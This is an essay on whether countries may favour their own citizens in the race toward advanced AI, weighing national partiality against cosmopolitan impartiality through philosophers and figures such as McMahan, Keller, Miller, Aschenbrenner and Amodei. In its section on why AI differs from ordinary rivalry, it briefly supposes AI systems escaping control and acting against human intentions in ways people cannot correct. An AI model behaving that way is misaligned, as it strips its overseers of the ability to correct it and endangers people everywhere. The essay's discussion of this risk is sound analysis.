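# Favoring one's own nation in advanced AI: national partiality and cosmopolitan impartiality

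## What it means to favor one's own nation in AI

National partiality in artificial intelligence (AI) means giving one's own country's interests extra weight in decisions about who builds advanced AI, how fast, and under what rules. Many people in the United States and China want their own country to lead. Philosophers have long debated whether anyone may favor compatriots at all, mostly in discussions of foreign aid and war.

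Suppose a government can speed up AI development at home by subsidizing data centers and dropping a rule that makes developers test their systems before release. Doing so raises the country's chance of leading in AI from 50 to 60 percent, but it also raises the chance of a worldwide catastrophe from 2 to 3 percent. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. If the country has 4 percent of the world's people, then 96 percent of the people who face the extra risk live elsewhere, and most of them get little from its lead.

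Whether a government should develop AI faster depends partly on the facts and partly on how much people in other countries count. A minister who favors going faster may be acting from loyalty to the country, a belief that its values are better, or fear of a rival. Of these three motives, loyalty raises the question of partiality most directly.

### Partiality and impartiality

Partiality means giving some people's interests more weight because of one's relation to them. A minister is partial if she approves the faster course because it benefits her compatriots, but would not have approved it for an equal benefit to the same number of foreigners. Impartiality, in the moral sense, means giving equal interests equal weight, no matter whose they are. An impartial minister counts a death abroad exactly as much as a death at home.

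"Impartial" also has a purely formal sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) gives the philosopher Bernard Gert's definition, on which a person is impartial toward a group in some respect if it makes no difference to their conduct which members gain or lose. So we always have to specify among whom someone is impartial, and about what. A professor on a hiring committee can be impartial among the candidates, and among her own children, and still put her children ahead of other people's. Governments are often impartial in the same limited way. A state may treat all its citizens alike and give foreigners no weight, so its fairness at home is no evidence that it will choose fairly when the risk falls mostly abroad.

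People can favor their compatriots without thinking foreigners are worth less. In *The Limits of National Partiality*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan points out that even if people have equal worth, how someone should treat them may also depend on their relation to that person. A mother who feeds her own child first need not believe that the neighbor's child is less important. McMahan is mainly interested in what he calls universalist nationalism, the view that members of every nation may favor their own. He dismisses the cruder view, that only *our* nation may do so and others should submit, as not worth discussing. He also concedes that national partiality is still hard to reconcile with equal worth, since giving priority to conationals looks, on its face, like unequal concern.

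According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Justice*, Alasdair MacIntyre held that the patriotic and impartial standpoints are systematically incompatible. In his view, the conflict appears when resources are scarce, because impartial morality counts each person equally, while patriotism requires each of us to strive for our own community. A lead in AI is scarce in this way, because two countries cannot both be first.

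A special obligation is a duty that someone owes to particular people because of a relationship, promise or role, such as a government's duty to pay its own retirees' pensions. Philosophers contrast it with a natural duty, which everyone owes to everyone. *Special Obligations*, Diane Jeske's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example of each. If you know that somebody has poisoned a stranger's drink, you must warn the stranger, and so must anyone else who knows. But if you promised to remind a friend that she gave up alcohol for Lent, you have that duty because you made the promise. The minister has a special obligation to look after citizens' prosperity and, on most views, a natural duty not to endanger other people in any country.

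The last pair of terms sorts reasons by who has them. An agent-neutral reason is one that anyone has, whatever their nationality, such as "this outcome is better for the world". An agent-relative reason refers back to the person who has it, such as "this is my country". Thomas Nagel drew the line by writing reasons out as general rules, a method that Michael Ridge explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* with the case of phoning a friend. Adapted to nations, the rules look like this, where *p* is any person and *A* any action:

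- Agent-neutral: if *A* will make people safer, then *p* has reason to promote *A*.
- Agent-relative: if *A* will make *p*'s compatriots safer, then *p* has reason to promote *A*.

Both rules apply to everyone, but the agent-relative rule gives an American and a Chinese citizen different aims, because "*p*'s compatriots" refers to different people in each case. In a contest, those aims can clash. To tell which kind of reason one has been given, one can ask whether it would still be a reason for someone from a third country. "Our lead would make a catastrophe less likely" is, if true, a reason for a Brazilian too, but "Our lead would make us rich" is not. Reasons of both kinds can support the same policy.

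A government can put its own citizens first for impartial reasons. It knows their needs and already has the schools and tax offices to act on them, so the world might be better off if each government looked after its own people. Consequentialists, who judge actions only by how much good they do, defend care for friends and family in much the same way. Jeske objects that this defense holds only when such care produces the best results. If a consequentialist can give *x* units of good to a friend or *x* + 1 to a stranger, with no side effects, she must choose the stranger. Partiality therefore shows only when favoring one's own does less good overall. A minister who speeds up AI development because the whole world will benefit is not being partial, but one who would do so even if the world ended up worse off is.

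### Cosmopolitanism, world government, nations and states

Moral cosmopolitanism is the view that every person is of equal moral concern regardless of nationality. Pauline Kleingeld and Eric Brown distinguish strict and moderate forms in their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on cosmopolitanism. Strict cosmopolitans such as Peter Singer hold that the duty to help people is no stronger when they are compatriots. Moderates such as Samuel Scheffler agree that the duty extends to everyone, but think we also have special duties to compatriots. A minister who holds the moderate view could therefore give extra weight to the home country's interests, but any cosmopolitan minister must also take the interests of people in other countries into account.

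None of this is a proposal for world government. Kleingeld and Brown point out that few cosmopolitans have ever defended a world state, in reply to the common criticism that cosmopolitanism is meaningless without one. Immanuel Kant, the best-known cosmopolitan of the eighteenth century, preferred a federation of free states to a universal monarchy. Catherine Lu recounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) that he feared a "universal despotism" would end in "the graveyard of freedom".

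The political theorist Pavel Dufek dissents in *Moral Cosmopolitanism*, arguing that cosmopolitans who keep their strong claims about global justice do need a state-like global body with the power to coerce. That seems right about compliance in AI, since a government that slows down for foreigners' sake has no guarantee that its rivals will slow down too. But the argument is weaker when applied to a single government deciding how to use power it already holds, because a minister deciding whether to drop a testing rule can consider foreigners' interests even if no such body exists.

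"Nation" and "state" also mean different things, though people often use the words interchangeably. A state is a set of governing institutions with a territory and citizens. A nation is a group of people who share something, such as a language, a history, a religion or a set of institutions, and who recognize one another as sharing an identity. McMahan stresses that no single shared feature is essential. Observers therefore disagree about whether the United States is one nation, one nation with many cultures, or a state containing several nations. Many nationalists in Scotland and Quebec want self-government but not a sovereign state.

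The difference between citizenship and nationality matters because the two ties may support different duties. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nationalism*, David Miller traces duties between fellow citizens to reciprocity. I benefit when you obey the law and pay your taxes, so I owe you the same. He traces duties between fellow nationals to the shared identity itself. A researcher who grew up in China and now holds an American passport may feel tied to China by nationality and to the United States by citizenship. States make most AI policy, and they restrict exports and sign treaties on behalf of all their citizens, including those who identify with another nation. "Nation" here therefore means a state together with its citizens, and "compatriots" means fellow citizens, except where an argument depends on shared identity.

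### Why AI may differ from ordinary economic rivalry

A country that falls behind in making cars loses jobs and profits, but its people can still buy good cars, often for less, and its industry can try again ten years later. If a foreign carmaker fails, the damage mostly stays with that firm, its workers and its customers. People who think the contest over AI is different usually have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people across all cognitive work, from writing software to planning a military campaign.

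They worry first that a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else, could be permanent. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs how a country might get one. First, AI systems take over most AI research, so the pace of human researchers no longer limits progress. The country with the best systems then improves them fastest, and its lead widens. It uses that lead to develop military technology, such as cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, or missile defenses good enough to undo nuclear deterrence. Finally, it can use threats or attacks to force every other country to shut down its AI programs, after which nobody can catch up.

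Someone can regard today's lead in AI as modest and still think it could become decisive, because a lead of a few months means a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. A follower who stays seven months behind has about two-thirds of the leader's capability if capability, on some suitable scale, doubles every year, but only 1/128 if it doubles every month. This arithmetic is only illustrative, because there is no agreed scale of capability, AI research could run short of chips or electricity, and a rival might steal or copy the leader's methods.

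The other worry is the risk of losing control, where AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct them. Amadori and colleagues find that people who expect this outcome and people who expect one country to dominate largely agree about how fast AI will improve and how powerful it will become, but disagree about whether its builders will be able to control it. This is perhaps the most important disagreement for the question of national partiality. Coming first may greatly benefit the builders' compatriots if the builders keep control, but if they lose it, even the winning country gains nothing, and people in countries that never entered the contest suffer too.

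Racing means developing AI mainly to beat a rival, and accepting less safety to move faster. A government that drops its testing rule to stay ahead is racing. It gives its own citizens a better chance at the benefits of being first, but people in other countries bear part of the added risk.

Some experts accept neither worry. According to what Amadori and colleagues call the replacement doctrine, AI will automate much of what people do, and may concentrate wealth badly, but it won't overturn the existing economic and geopolitical order. If that is right, the contest over AI more closely resembles earlier industrial rivalries, and favoring one's own country raises fairly familiar questions about trade and jobs. The matter is unsettled, but a minister would have to be very sure of the replacement doctrine to ignore the other two possibilities, given how much would be at stake if either came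 true.

### The United States and China in late 2026

The rivalry most people have in mind is between the United States and China. The United States is ahead, by a margin that depends on the measure. On the capabilities index of the research group Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing center, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. The gap in performance scores looks much smaller, at 2.7 percent in Stanford's AI Index, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), and around 3 percent in the state newspaper China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). These figures can all be right, since a model can score within a few points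 of the leader and still need months to catch up. Rankings also change quickly. Kimi K3, from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). China's deeper problem is its supply of chips. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei, the main Chinese supplier, smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable high-speed memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of that of the American firm Nvidia. The US government restricts China's access to advanced chips and accuses Chinese developers of copying American models on an industrial scale. China's leaders want faster development and technological self-reliance. Both governments voice alarm about AI's dangers and discuss them with each other while pressing ahead with development.

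### Who faces the choice

Other people besides the minister have to decide how much foreigners count. Citizens do so when they vote, and when they support or oppose a policy of staying ahead whatever the consequences. National leaders set subsidies, export controls and safety rules, and they hold office on behalf of one people. AI companies, which often have staff and customers in many countries, decide how quickly to release new systems and which governments to sell to. Researchers decide which country and employer to work for, and whether to publish a result that a rival could use.

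## Telling loyalty apart from claims of better values

Many people who want their country to lead in advanced AI combine appeals to loyalty, claims of better values and fear of a rival. But these arguments need different evidence and can persuade different audiences.

### Three arguments for a national lead

The partiality argument holds that our nation should lead because it is ours. Its defenders must show that sharing a country gives people a reason to favor one another, and that this reason outweighs the harm the contest does to everyone else. They don't have to prove anything about the rival's government. Even if they succeed, they will persuade only compatriots, because a Chinese citizen who accepts the principle will conclude that China should lead. That citizen may grant that Americans are entitled to try, much as parents accept that other parents will compete for the last place at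 a good school, but has no reason to hope that the Americans succeed.

The value-superiority argument is that a nation should lead because its institutions or values would serve the world better. Fair courts and honest elections at home are not enough to establish this. A defender of the argument needs evidence of how each government treats people who cannot vote it out, especially foreigners, and some reason to expect that treatment to last once the government has far more power. The comparison should also include a world in which no single country leads. The argument fails if both governments would treat the rest of the world the same way once they had a decisive lead, even if one is much more pleasant to live under. If the argument succeeds, it can persuade people of any nationality. A Chinese dissident could accept it and want the United States to lead, and an American who decided that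 Norway would serve the world better, and was able to build AGI, ought to want Norway to lead.

The value-superiority argument also limits what the leading country may do to get there. The minister's faster course adds ten percentage points to the country's chance of leading and one point to the chance of a worldwide catastrophe. On this argument the trade is worth making only if

0.10 × (the world's gain from the country's lead) > 0.01 × (the world's loss in a catastrophe).

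The world's gain from the lead must therefore be more than a tenth of what it would lose in the catastrophe. Gains to compatriots count the same as gains to anyone else.

According to the defensive argument, a nation must lead, or keep up, to avoid domination by a rival. This assumes that the rival could gain a dominating lead, would be willing to use it, and would be harder to stop by other means, such as deterrence or an agreement that both sides can check. Evidence against any of these assumptions weakens the argument. Hardly anyone denies that a country may protect itself, so people everywhere can accept the argument in principle. But citizens of the rival country may be able to make the same argument for their own side, and people in a third country may fear both. The argument also tends to support less than its users want, because a balance in which neither side dominates would be enough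 to protect the country from domination.

### A test in three steps

All three arguments can lead to the same policy, so a speaker's preferred policy is no guide to which of them is at work. It is more useful to ask what the speaker would want if things were different:

1. Hold the facts about both countries fixed and change the speaker's nationality. Would the same person, born in the rival country, still accept the conclusion?
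2. Hold nationality fixed and let the speaker's country lose its better institutions, until its government is no better than the rival's. Does the speaker still want it to lead?
3. Restore the institutions and remove the threat. Suppose everyone knows that no lead in AI, however large, would let one country dominate another. Does the speaker still want a lead?

Unless the threat is removed, the partiality and defensive arguments would be hard to tell apart. Both usually favor whichever country the speaker belongs to, and both still apply if that country's institutions decay, since a badly governed country is still the speaker's own and may still have a dangerous rival.

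| Argument | Speaker born in the rival country | Speaker's country loses its better institutions | No lead can bring domination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partiality | Wants the rival country to lead | Still wants own country to lead | Still wants own country to lead |
| Value-superiority | Wants the same country to lead as before | Has no reason left to prefer own country | Still wants the better-governed country to lead, if the world would benefit in other ways |
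| Defense | Wants the rival country to lead or keep up, if the other would dominate it | Still wants own country to lead or keep up | No longer needs a lead |

Whether the defensive argument still holds after a change of nationality depends on the facts. If each country would dominate the other given the chance, citizens of both can use the argument. If only one would, its citizens have nothing to defend against, and a fair-minded one could agree that the other country should stay ahead. In that case the defensive argument depends on a claim about how the two governments behave, which brings it close to value-superiority. American writers on AI often combine the two arguments in this way.

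The test works better for classifying arguments than for classifying people. Someone may sincerely hold all three, and few of us can predict how we would feel if our country's institutions collapsed. An American who would want her country to lead no matter how badly it was governed may still be right about how well it is governed now.

### Aschenbrenner, Amodei and the AI Action Plan

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one of the best-known cases for American leadership in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays about superintelligence, or AI far more capable than any human. One chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, begins with defense, and its main example is the Gulf War of 1991. An American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed Iraq's army, then the fourth-largest in the world, in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost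 292 people, and Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be equally decisive, and might even let its holder destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before they could be used. The example supports the claim that a large lead brings dominance, but not the claim that China would use one to attack, and he admits he doesn't know the Chinese leadership's intentions. A strategist in Beijing could cite the same war to argue that China must not fall behind the United States.

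Aschenbrenner says his worry about dictators goes beyond "our values are better". He believes in democracy because he does *not* know which values are right, so he trusts institutions that let people experiment and correct their mistakes. A dictator with superintelligence could end this, because robot police and soldiers programmed to obey one man would never stage a coup or join a revolt. This is still a value-superiority claim as this report uses the term, but a modest one about institutions. It also holds up well for people of other nationalities, since a Chinese citizen who is unsure which values are right has the same reason to want mistakes to stay correctable.

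It is more vulnerable to the loss of institutions. Obedient robot soldiers would protect an elected president from revolt just as well as they would protect a dictator, and Aschenbrenner expects that anyone with such power would struggle to resist using it. In response, he mostly hopes that Americans can rely on the wisdom of the Constitution's framers. This gives a doubtful reader little reason to believe that constitutional checks would hold.

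Aschenbrenner also makes a safety argument for an American lead. A country two years ahead could pause for six months during the most dangerous period to make sure it can control its systems, while a country two months ahead could not. The pause would benefit everyone, but it depends on the size of the lead, and a two-year Chinese lead would allow the same pause. The argument favors an American lead only if the United States would be more likely to spend the time on safety. Aschenbrenner would also have the United States offer China noninterference and a share of the benefits once it was clearly winning. A purely partial argument wouldn't require this offer. The offer gives Chinese readers some reason to accept an American lead, if they trust the United States to keep its word.

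In *Parting Thoughts*, which closes the series, Aschenbrenner writes that "America must lead" and that American AI laboratories "must put the national interest first". This goes further than his argument about institutions, which would favor any democracy able to build superintelligence first. Perhaps he thinks that only the United States can, and that its interest and the free world's coincide. But if those interests ever diverged, a laboratory that put the national interest first would be acting from partiality. *Against Aschenbrenner* attacks the defensive side of his case, arguing that treating AI as a matter of national security helps create the dangerous world he describes. If so, the threat results partly from acting on his argument, and a defender of the argument can't treat the threat as fixed.

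In 2024 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed an "entente", an alliance of democracies that would reach powerful AI before authoritarian states do. According to *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), he and Sam Altman of OpenAI both hold that a more democratic world depends on democracies getting there first. Since a country qualifies for the alliance by its form of government, the argument doesn't change with the speaker's nationality, and a member that stopped being a democracy would no longer qualify. In 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, Amodei defended export controls on similar grounds, as a way to keep the United States ahead of an authoritarian China.

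Amodei's 2026 essays are harder to place. He opens *The Adolescence of Technology* by asking how a civilization gets through its technological adolescence without destroying itself, and in a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he expects AI to "test who we are as a species". Here "we" means humanity, but elsewhere in the essay the sides are democracies and autocracies. The Decoder reports that his central demand is that democracies use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries. Loyalty to the United States alone would not require that limit, but favoring the country for its institutions does, because those institutions have to stay better. Amodei also wants to use AI to weaken autocracies from the inside, which is more than defense requires. In June 2026 he called AI models tools of "global and national strategic consequence" and asked for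 a global, collective policy response. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* emphasizes the national part and reports that he presents AI as a strategic weapon of nation-states.

A critic in Current Affairs finds all this shockingly simplistic, a story of good democracies stopping bad autocracies, and objects that Amodei is giving more power to a military under a president the critic considers an imperialist. This objection disputes the facts behind the value-superiority argument, not its form. If American institutions don't restrain American power, they are no reason to trust it with more. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark argues that the strategy is against the national security interests of the United States, whatever one's ethics or geopolitical preferences. If he is right, even an American who cares only about the United States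 should reject it.

The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan, titled in part "Winning the Race," states that it is "imperative" for the United States and its allies to win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who separate the self-interested case for racing from the moral one, quote this statement. On its own, it fits all three arguments, since someone could agree with it out of loyalty to the United States, admiration for American institutions, or fear of China. But defense doesn't strictly require winning, because a country is also safe from domination if nobody wins. The defensive argument supports seeking dominance only if one also assumes that somebody is bound to win.

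Speakers in Congress mix the arguments too. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach grouped statements by theme and identified three beliefs that industry representatives often voiced and senators took up. Two were that AI will bring tremendous benefits and that its development is inevitable. She calls the third "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies are doing necessary work by building technology that promotes the country's culture, values and interests.

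The statements that Leach quotes under this heading differ a good deal. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia wanted to balance security and misuse against "preserving the U.S. lead", but in the quoted passage he gave no reason for wanting the lead. Senator Chris Coons gave a reason that a Brazilian could share. He worried that China was building AI to reinforce the Communist Party's core values, and wanted to promote AI that strengthens open markets, open societies and democracy. Rijul Gupta, head of the company Deep Media, warned that copying China's state-driven regulation would harm the public, but this view about how to regulate AI in America doesn't directly bear on which country should lead.

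Leach gives representative quotations but no counts, so her study is good evidence that speakers combine national claims with claims about values, but not of how often they do. Her definition of AI nationalism also combines values and interests. We can't tell from her study whether the speakers would have separated the two if a senator had pressed them.

### McMahan on national character

McMahan argues that even if one nation really does have better institutions or more admirable people, this does not give its members a stronger case for favoring one another.

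He considers nationalists who believe in a national character, a set of virtues that sets their people above others. If only their own culture prizes these traits, the nationalists' admiration is suspect, because the culture that produced the traits also taught them to admire them, and the admiration flatters them. If the traits are good by anyone's standards, foreigners have the same reason to favor this nation as its own members do. That reason is agent-neutral, but universalist nationalism needs agent-relative reasons.

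McMahan adds that national character is at best a statistical generalization. Many members of a nation lack its typical traits and many outsiders have them, so an American who favored people for their love of democracy would have to favor a Chinese democrat over an American who despised elections. Shared values also cannot create duties. Two philosophers who both prize rational argument may perhaps favor each other a little, but they have no duty to. Such a duty would lose its basis if one of them converted to mysticism, yet people can't escape a duty just by converting.

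A value that only one culture recognizes may still be correct, since other cultures may have missed something. McMahan claims only that the lack of wider recognition is a reason to doubt it. He also holds that a group conspicuously unworthy of allegiance loses any claim to favor its own members, so justified partiality may require some minimum of decency, even though virtue beyond that minimum doesn't strengthen the justification.

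McMahan wrote about the character of individuals, but his reasoning applies equally to institutions. If American courts and elections are a reason for the United States to lead in AI, they are a reason for a Brazilian to want that too, but they don't justify counting an American's welfare for more than a Brazilian's once the United States has the lead. A government that justifies its lead by its institutions and then uses that lead to favor its own citizens needs a separate defense of the partiality.

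### Keller's charge of bad faith

Loyalty can also affect what people believe about their country's merits. In *Against patriotism* (2009), the philosopher Simon Keller admits that supporting the Geelong football club affects his own beliefs in a similar way. When the umpire rules against Geelong, Keller usually decides that the umpire is wrong, although the umpire is close to the play and Keller is far away in the stands.

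The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Patriotism* (2009) sets out Keller's argument that patriots are in a worse position than football supporters. You can love your father while thinking little of his qualities, but a patriot endorses her country and, if asked why she is loyal to it, will name its virtues and achievements. Yet she is loyal because the country is hers, and she wouldn't transfer her allegiance if a neighboring country turned out to have more of those virtues. Her loyalty gives her a motive to find virtues in her country whether or not the evidence supports them. She can't admit this motive and remain a patriot, so she hides it from herself. Keller calls this bad faith and concludes that there is a presumptive case for regarding patriotism as a vice.

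In *Patriotism Without Bad Faith*, Callan (2011) gives the example of young American infantrymen in the Second World War, who typically believed that their country led the world in technology and made the best tanks. Only the brightest noticed that German tanks seriously outgunned theirs, and they then had to explain this away. A loyal citizen might likewise explain away evidence that a rival country's AI models are better, or evidence about its government's intentions.

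The charge doesn't refute any particular claim that a nation has better values, because a biased belief can still be true. But if Americans tend to conclude that the United States would be the best leader in AI, and Chinese citizens tend to conclude that China would, then nationality is partly shaping a judgment that should rest on evidence. People with no country in the contest are probably better judges, though they have interests of their own. In Sardoč and Keller's 2023 interview, *The trouble with patriotism*, Keller advises that patriotism, if it must exist, should be ironic, something people can turn off whenever matters become serious. Few matters are more serious than advanced AI, which might let one country dominate the rest.

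The American poet Anthony Hecht is a good counterexample to Keller's strongest claim, that patriotism always involves bad faith. As an infantryman in the same war, Hecht saw machine gunners from his own company kill a group of German women and children who were carrying white flags. His comrades spent the day making excuses, and he lost every trace of patriotism. Costa (2011) points out in *The Fragility of Patriotism* that Hecht had been patriotic enough to risk his life, yet he changed his mind when he met the evidence. Keller could reply that Hecht had always been disposed to deceive himself and that the horror merely overwhelmed this disposition, but Costa objects that no case could then count against the theory. She also notes that everyone, including scientists, tries to fit new evidence into existing beliefs, and that this becomes bad faith only when people keep doing it almost no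 matter what they learn. Costa still agrees with Keller that bad faith too often sustains patriotism, and she thinks that an honest patriotism must be fragile.

*When Should The Patriot Abandon Their Country?* defends *critical patriotism*, which involves this kind of conditional loyalty. A critical patriot is committed to her nation's ideals and need not love the country unconditionally. If its institutions decayed, she could withdraw her support for its lead in AI, as a consistent believer in the superiority of its values would. It would be a good sign of honesty if she could say in advance which changes would make her do so.

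Callan replies to Keller differently, by separating love of a state from love of a people. He describes Zarah Ghahramani, a student whom the Iranian authorities imprisoned and tortured for her part in protests. In her cell she consoled herself with the thought that she would still have Iran. Callan argues that such love needs no flattering picture of the state, because its justification is the worth of the people's lives and a reasonable hope that they can build just institutions. Costa doubts that the two loves can be separated so neatly, since unjust governments often have the active support of many of their people, and in bad enough conditions hope for just institutions may itself be bad faith. Even if Callan is right, his reply gives little support to someone who wants her own state to lead in AI. He assumes that Iranians are as able as anyone to create just institutions, and every people's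 lives have worth, so his defense doesn't single out any country as the best leader.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Keller may also neglect patriots who see their country as an unfinished project. They need only believe that it can do better and that they can help. That belief is easier to hold honestly than a belief in past greatness, although Keller warns that it too can conceal a flattering story. It has a drawback when applied to AI, because a country that could become fit to hold a decisive lead may not yet be fit when it gains one.

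A patriot can also stop appealing to merit and answer that this is her country and her home, and that she needs no further reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this as patriotism, though not of a virtuous kind, and quotes J. G. Zimmermann's remark that love of country is often no more than the love of an ass for its stall. The answer is at least honest, since it includes no belief about the country's merits that loyalty could distort. An American who gives this answer about AI has dropped the claim that her country's values are better and kept only her partiality. She then has to show that its being her own country is a reason to favor it.

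## What could justify special concern for compatriots

The philosopher Thomas Hurka opens *The justification of national partiality* (1997) by asking whether favoring one's compatriots is more like favoring one's own children or favoring people of one's own race. Nearly everyone thinks that parents may care more about their own children than about strangers, and most would say that they should, but nearly everyone condemns racial favoritism. To answer Hurka's question, we need to know what makes partiality acceptable in general and whether the relationship between compatriots has that feature.

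### Families, races and nations

Brighouse and Swift, in *Legitimate partiality, parents and patriots*, point out two differences between a nation and a family. Children start life helpless and benefit from having particular adults whose job is to look after them, and those adults benefit from doing it. Compatriots don't depend on one another like this, unless people need a shared nationality to have basic order and security, which Brighouse and Swift doubt. Family members also usually love each other, and help is worth more when it comes from someone who loves you, but most compatriots have never met.

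The comparison with race is harder to answer. Suppose two strangers are drowning and you can save only one. According to Bascara (2016), Paul Gomberg and Simon Keller hold that saving one because he is your compatriot is like saving him because he belongs to your race. Nations and races both consist of millions of people, nearly all strangers to one another, and most people are born into them. Bascara agrees about this case and thinks it would be fair to flip a coin.

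People feel close to almost any group, so our natural closeness to compatriots doesn't help justify special concern for them. McMahan cites experiments in which researchers told people that they belonged to a group who overestimate the number of dots flashed on a screen. Being told this was enough to make them favor other supposed overestimators and like underestimators less, even when they did not really overestimate.

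Some racial solidarity does seem acceptable, though. Few people object when members of a persecuted minority support each other, and McMahan explains this by their common fate as victims rather than by their race. Bascara defends national partiality with the same idea. She assumes, following the philosopher Thomas Pogge, that the world's economic institutions unjustly keep some countries poor. She argues that a Filipino may then work for the Philippines even if she could do more good in a poorer country, because it is better for an oppressed group to free itself than to wait for outsiders. But this defense doesn't apply to citizens of a rich and powerful country, who need to find something else that compatriots share and that members of a race, merely as such, do not.

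### The value of national ties

David Miller thinks that the tie itself is enough. Miller (2005), in *Reasonable partiality towards compatriots*, sets conditions that a group must meet before its members owe each other anything special, and argues that nations can meet them:

1. Members of a group have special duties to one another if their relationship is valuable in itself, does not rest on injustice, and has those duties as an integral part.
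2. National ties are valuable in themselves, and they need not rest on injustice.
3. Mutual duties are integral to a nation, since it could not work as an ethical community without them.
4. So compatriots have special duties to one another.

Friendship is the easiest test case. Two people who felt no duty to help each other would hardly be friends, so anyone who values friendship has to accept its duties. The condition about injustice excludes groups such as a club of landlords who meet to keep a minority out of the neighborhood, even if the members care about one another.

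The argument depends mostly on its second premise. Miller says that people who reject their national identity miss the chance to see their lives as part of a project that they inherited from earlier generations and could help to shape through politics. Brighouse and Swift reply that these goods come from political life, so citizens of a multinational state could enjoy them too, and perhaps members of a single worldwide political community could as well. Miller also values national feeling because it motivates people to support democracy and pay for a welfare state. If that is its main value, it justifies only the partiality that democracy and the welfare state need.

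Brighouse and Swift also question whether the value of national ties justifies partiality. National ties are presumably as valuable to Mozambicans as to the Swiss, so why should a Swiss citizen spend money on Swiss national life instead of helping Mozambicans enjoy theirs? Miller's defenders can borrow a reply from Samuel Scheffler, who holds that some relationships partly consist in treating the other person's needs as having a special claim. On this view, people who gave their compatriots no priority would not have that kind of relationship with them. Similarly, I might value your friendships as much as mine, but supporting yours would not make me a friend to anyone. This reply seems right, but it supports only *some* priority, and Brighouse and Swift are very skeptical that it could support anything like the priority that compatriots now give one another.

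A variant of the argument holds that the nation is valuable in itself, not just for what it does for its members. Charles Taylor observed that many French speakers in Quebec want French to survive there for generations. They needn't believe their great-grandchildren would lead worse lives in English, so they seem to regard the culture's survival as good in itself. Miklós (2009), in *Nationalist Criticisms of Cosmopolitan Justice*, objects that liberals think institutions matter only for what they do for individuals. He adds that someone could accept the value of national cultures without concluding that justice requires less for foreigners.

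Miller makes a similar claim for national self-determination. He says even liberals would not send troops or impose sanctions to reform a decent society that denied its people some liberal rights, and he takes this as a sign that they respect its self-determination. Miklós suspects the example is convincing because we dislike coercion. He thinks liberals would have no qualms about offering the same society a good trade deal in return for reform.

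Hurka's own defense appeals to shared history. Bascara explains it through Hurka's example of loving his wife. He loves her partly for her good qualities, such as kindness and intelligence, but if that were all, anyone equally kind and intelligent could replace her. He also loves her as the person with whom he has shared hardships and done good, and nobody else can have that history with him. Hurka thinks compatriots can likewise have both good qualities and a shared history. His argument has to depend mostly on the history, since good qualities alone would give foreigners the same reason to favor the nation's members as their compatriots have. It therefore requires that producing good together gives people reason to care specially about each other, and that nations have histories of this kind. The argument also answers Gomberg, because members of a race have not done anything together merely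 as members of that race.

Bascara tests Hurka's view on her own country. Filipinos twice removed corrupt presidents through peaceful mass protest, which seems to be the kind of history Hurka has in mind. But a drowning Filipino may have stayed home during the protests or supported the president. Bascara can share a history with her brother because they have dealt with each other directly, but she has never dealt with most of her compatriots.

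A defender could answer that people share in what their group achieves even if they never meet, as taxpayers do when they fund a public hospital. The tie between any two of them would be weak but real. However, people from different nations can share this kind of history too. Americans and Soviets worked together in the campaign that eradicated smallpox, which did more good than most national projects. On Hurka's principle, that gives them some reason to care specially about each other as well.

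### Reciprocity and gratitude

McMahan thinks compatriots owe each other something because of what they do for each other, not because of shared character. Miller bases duties between fellow citizens on reciprocity, and McMahan extends this to fellow nationals. Fair play requires people who benefit from a joint effort to contribute to it, and keeping a language and culture alive for the next generation is also a joint effort. McMahan notes that much of this cooperation is between citizens of one state, so his account overlaps with standard theories of why people should obey the law.

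The best objection to viewing a country as a mutual-benefit society is that this view doesn't match whom we count as members. *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (Goodin 1988) gives two examples. Guest workers may contribute for decades to a country that denies them many of the rights of citizens, but on this view they should be full members. The view also implies that a society owes nothing to people so severely disabled from birth that they will always receive more from it than they contribute, which almost nobody accepts. Goodin concludes that we must have some other reason for counting people as members.

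Borders might still be a rough way to pick out the people who benefit each other, since nobody can track who benefits whom among millions. Goodin admits this, but replies that borders obviously misclassify guest workers, and that countries leave this error uncorrected. McMahan can give a better answer, because he treats fair play as only one source of duties. Disabled citizens may have claims simply as people in need, or on some other ground. But then reciprocity no longer explains why we should favor *all* our compatriots, or only them. A foreign nurse who has worked in the country for 20 years has a stronger claim based on reciprocity than a citizen who left as a baby.

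McMahan argues that people owe gratitude to their nation itself because it has given them great benefits, including the language they think in, much of their art, many of their values, and the roads and institutions that earlier generations built. In his view, the fitting way to show this gratitude is to sustain the nation and pass it on, which usually involves helping its present members. The nation does not need to be better than others, just as we can owe our parents gratitude even if they were unremarkable parents. Someone who finds her nation deficient may show gratitude by improving it, for instance by borrowing from other cultures.

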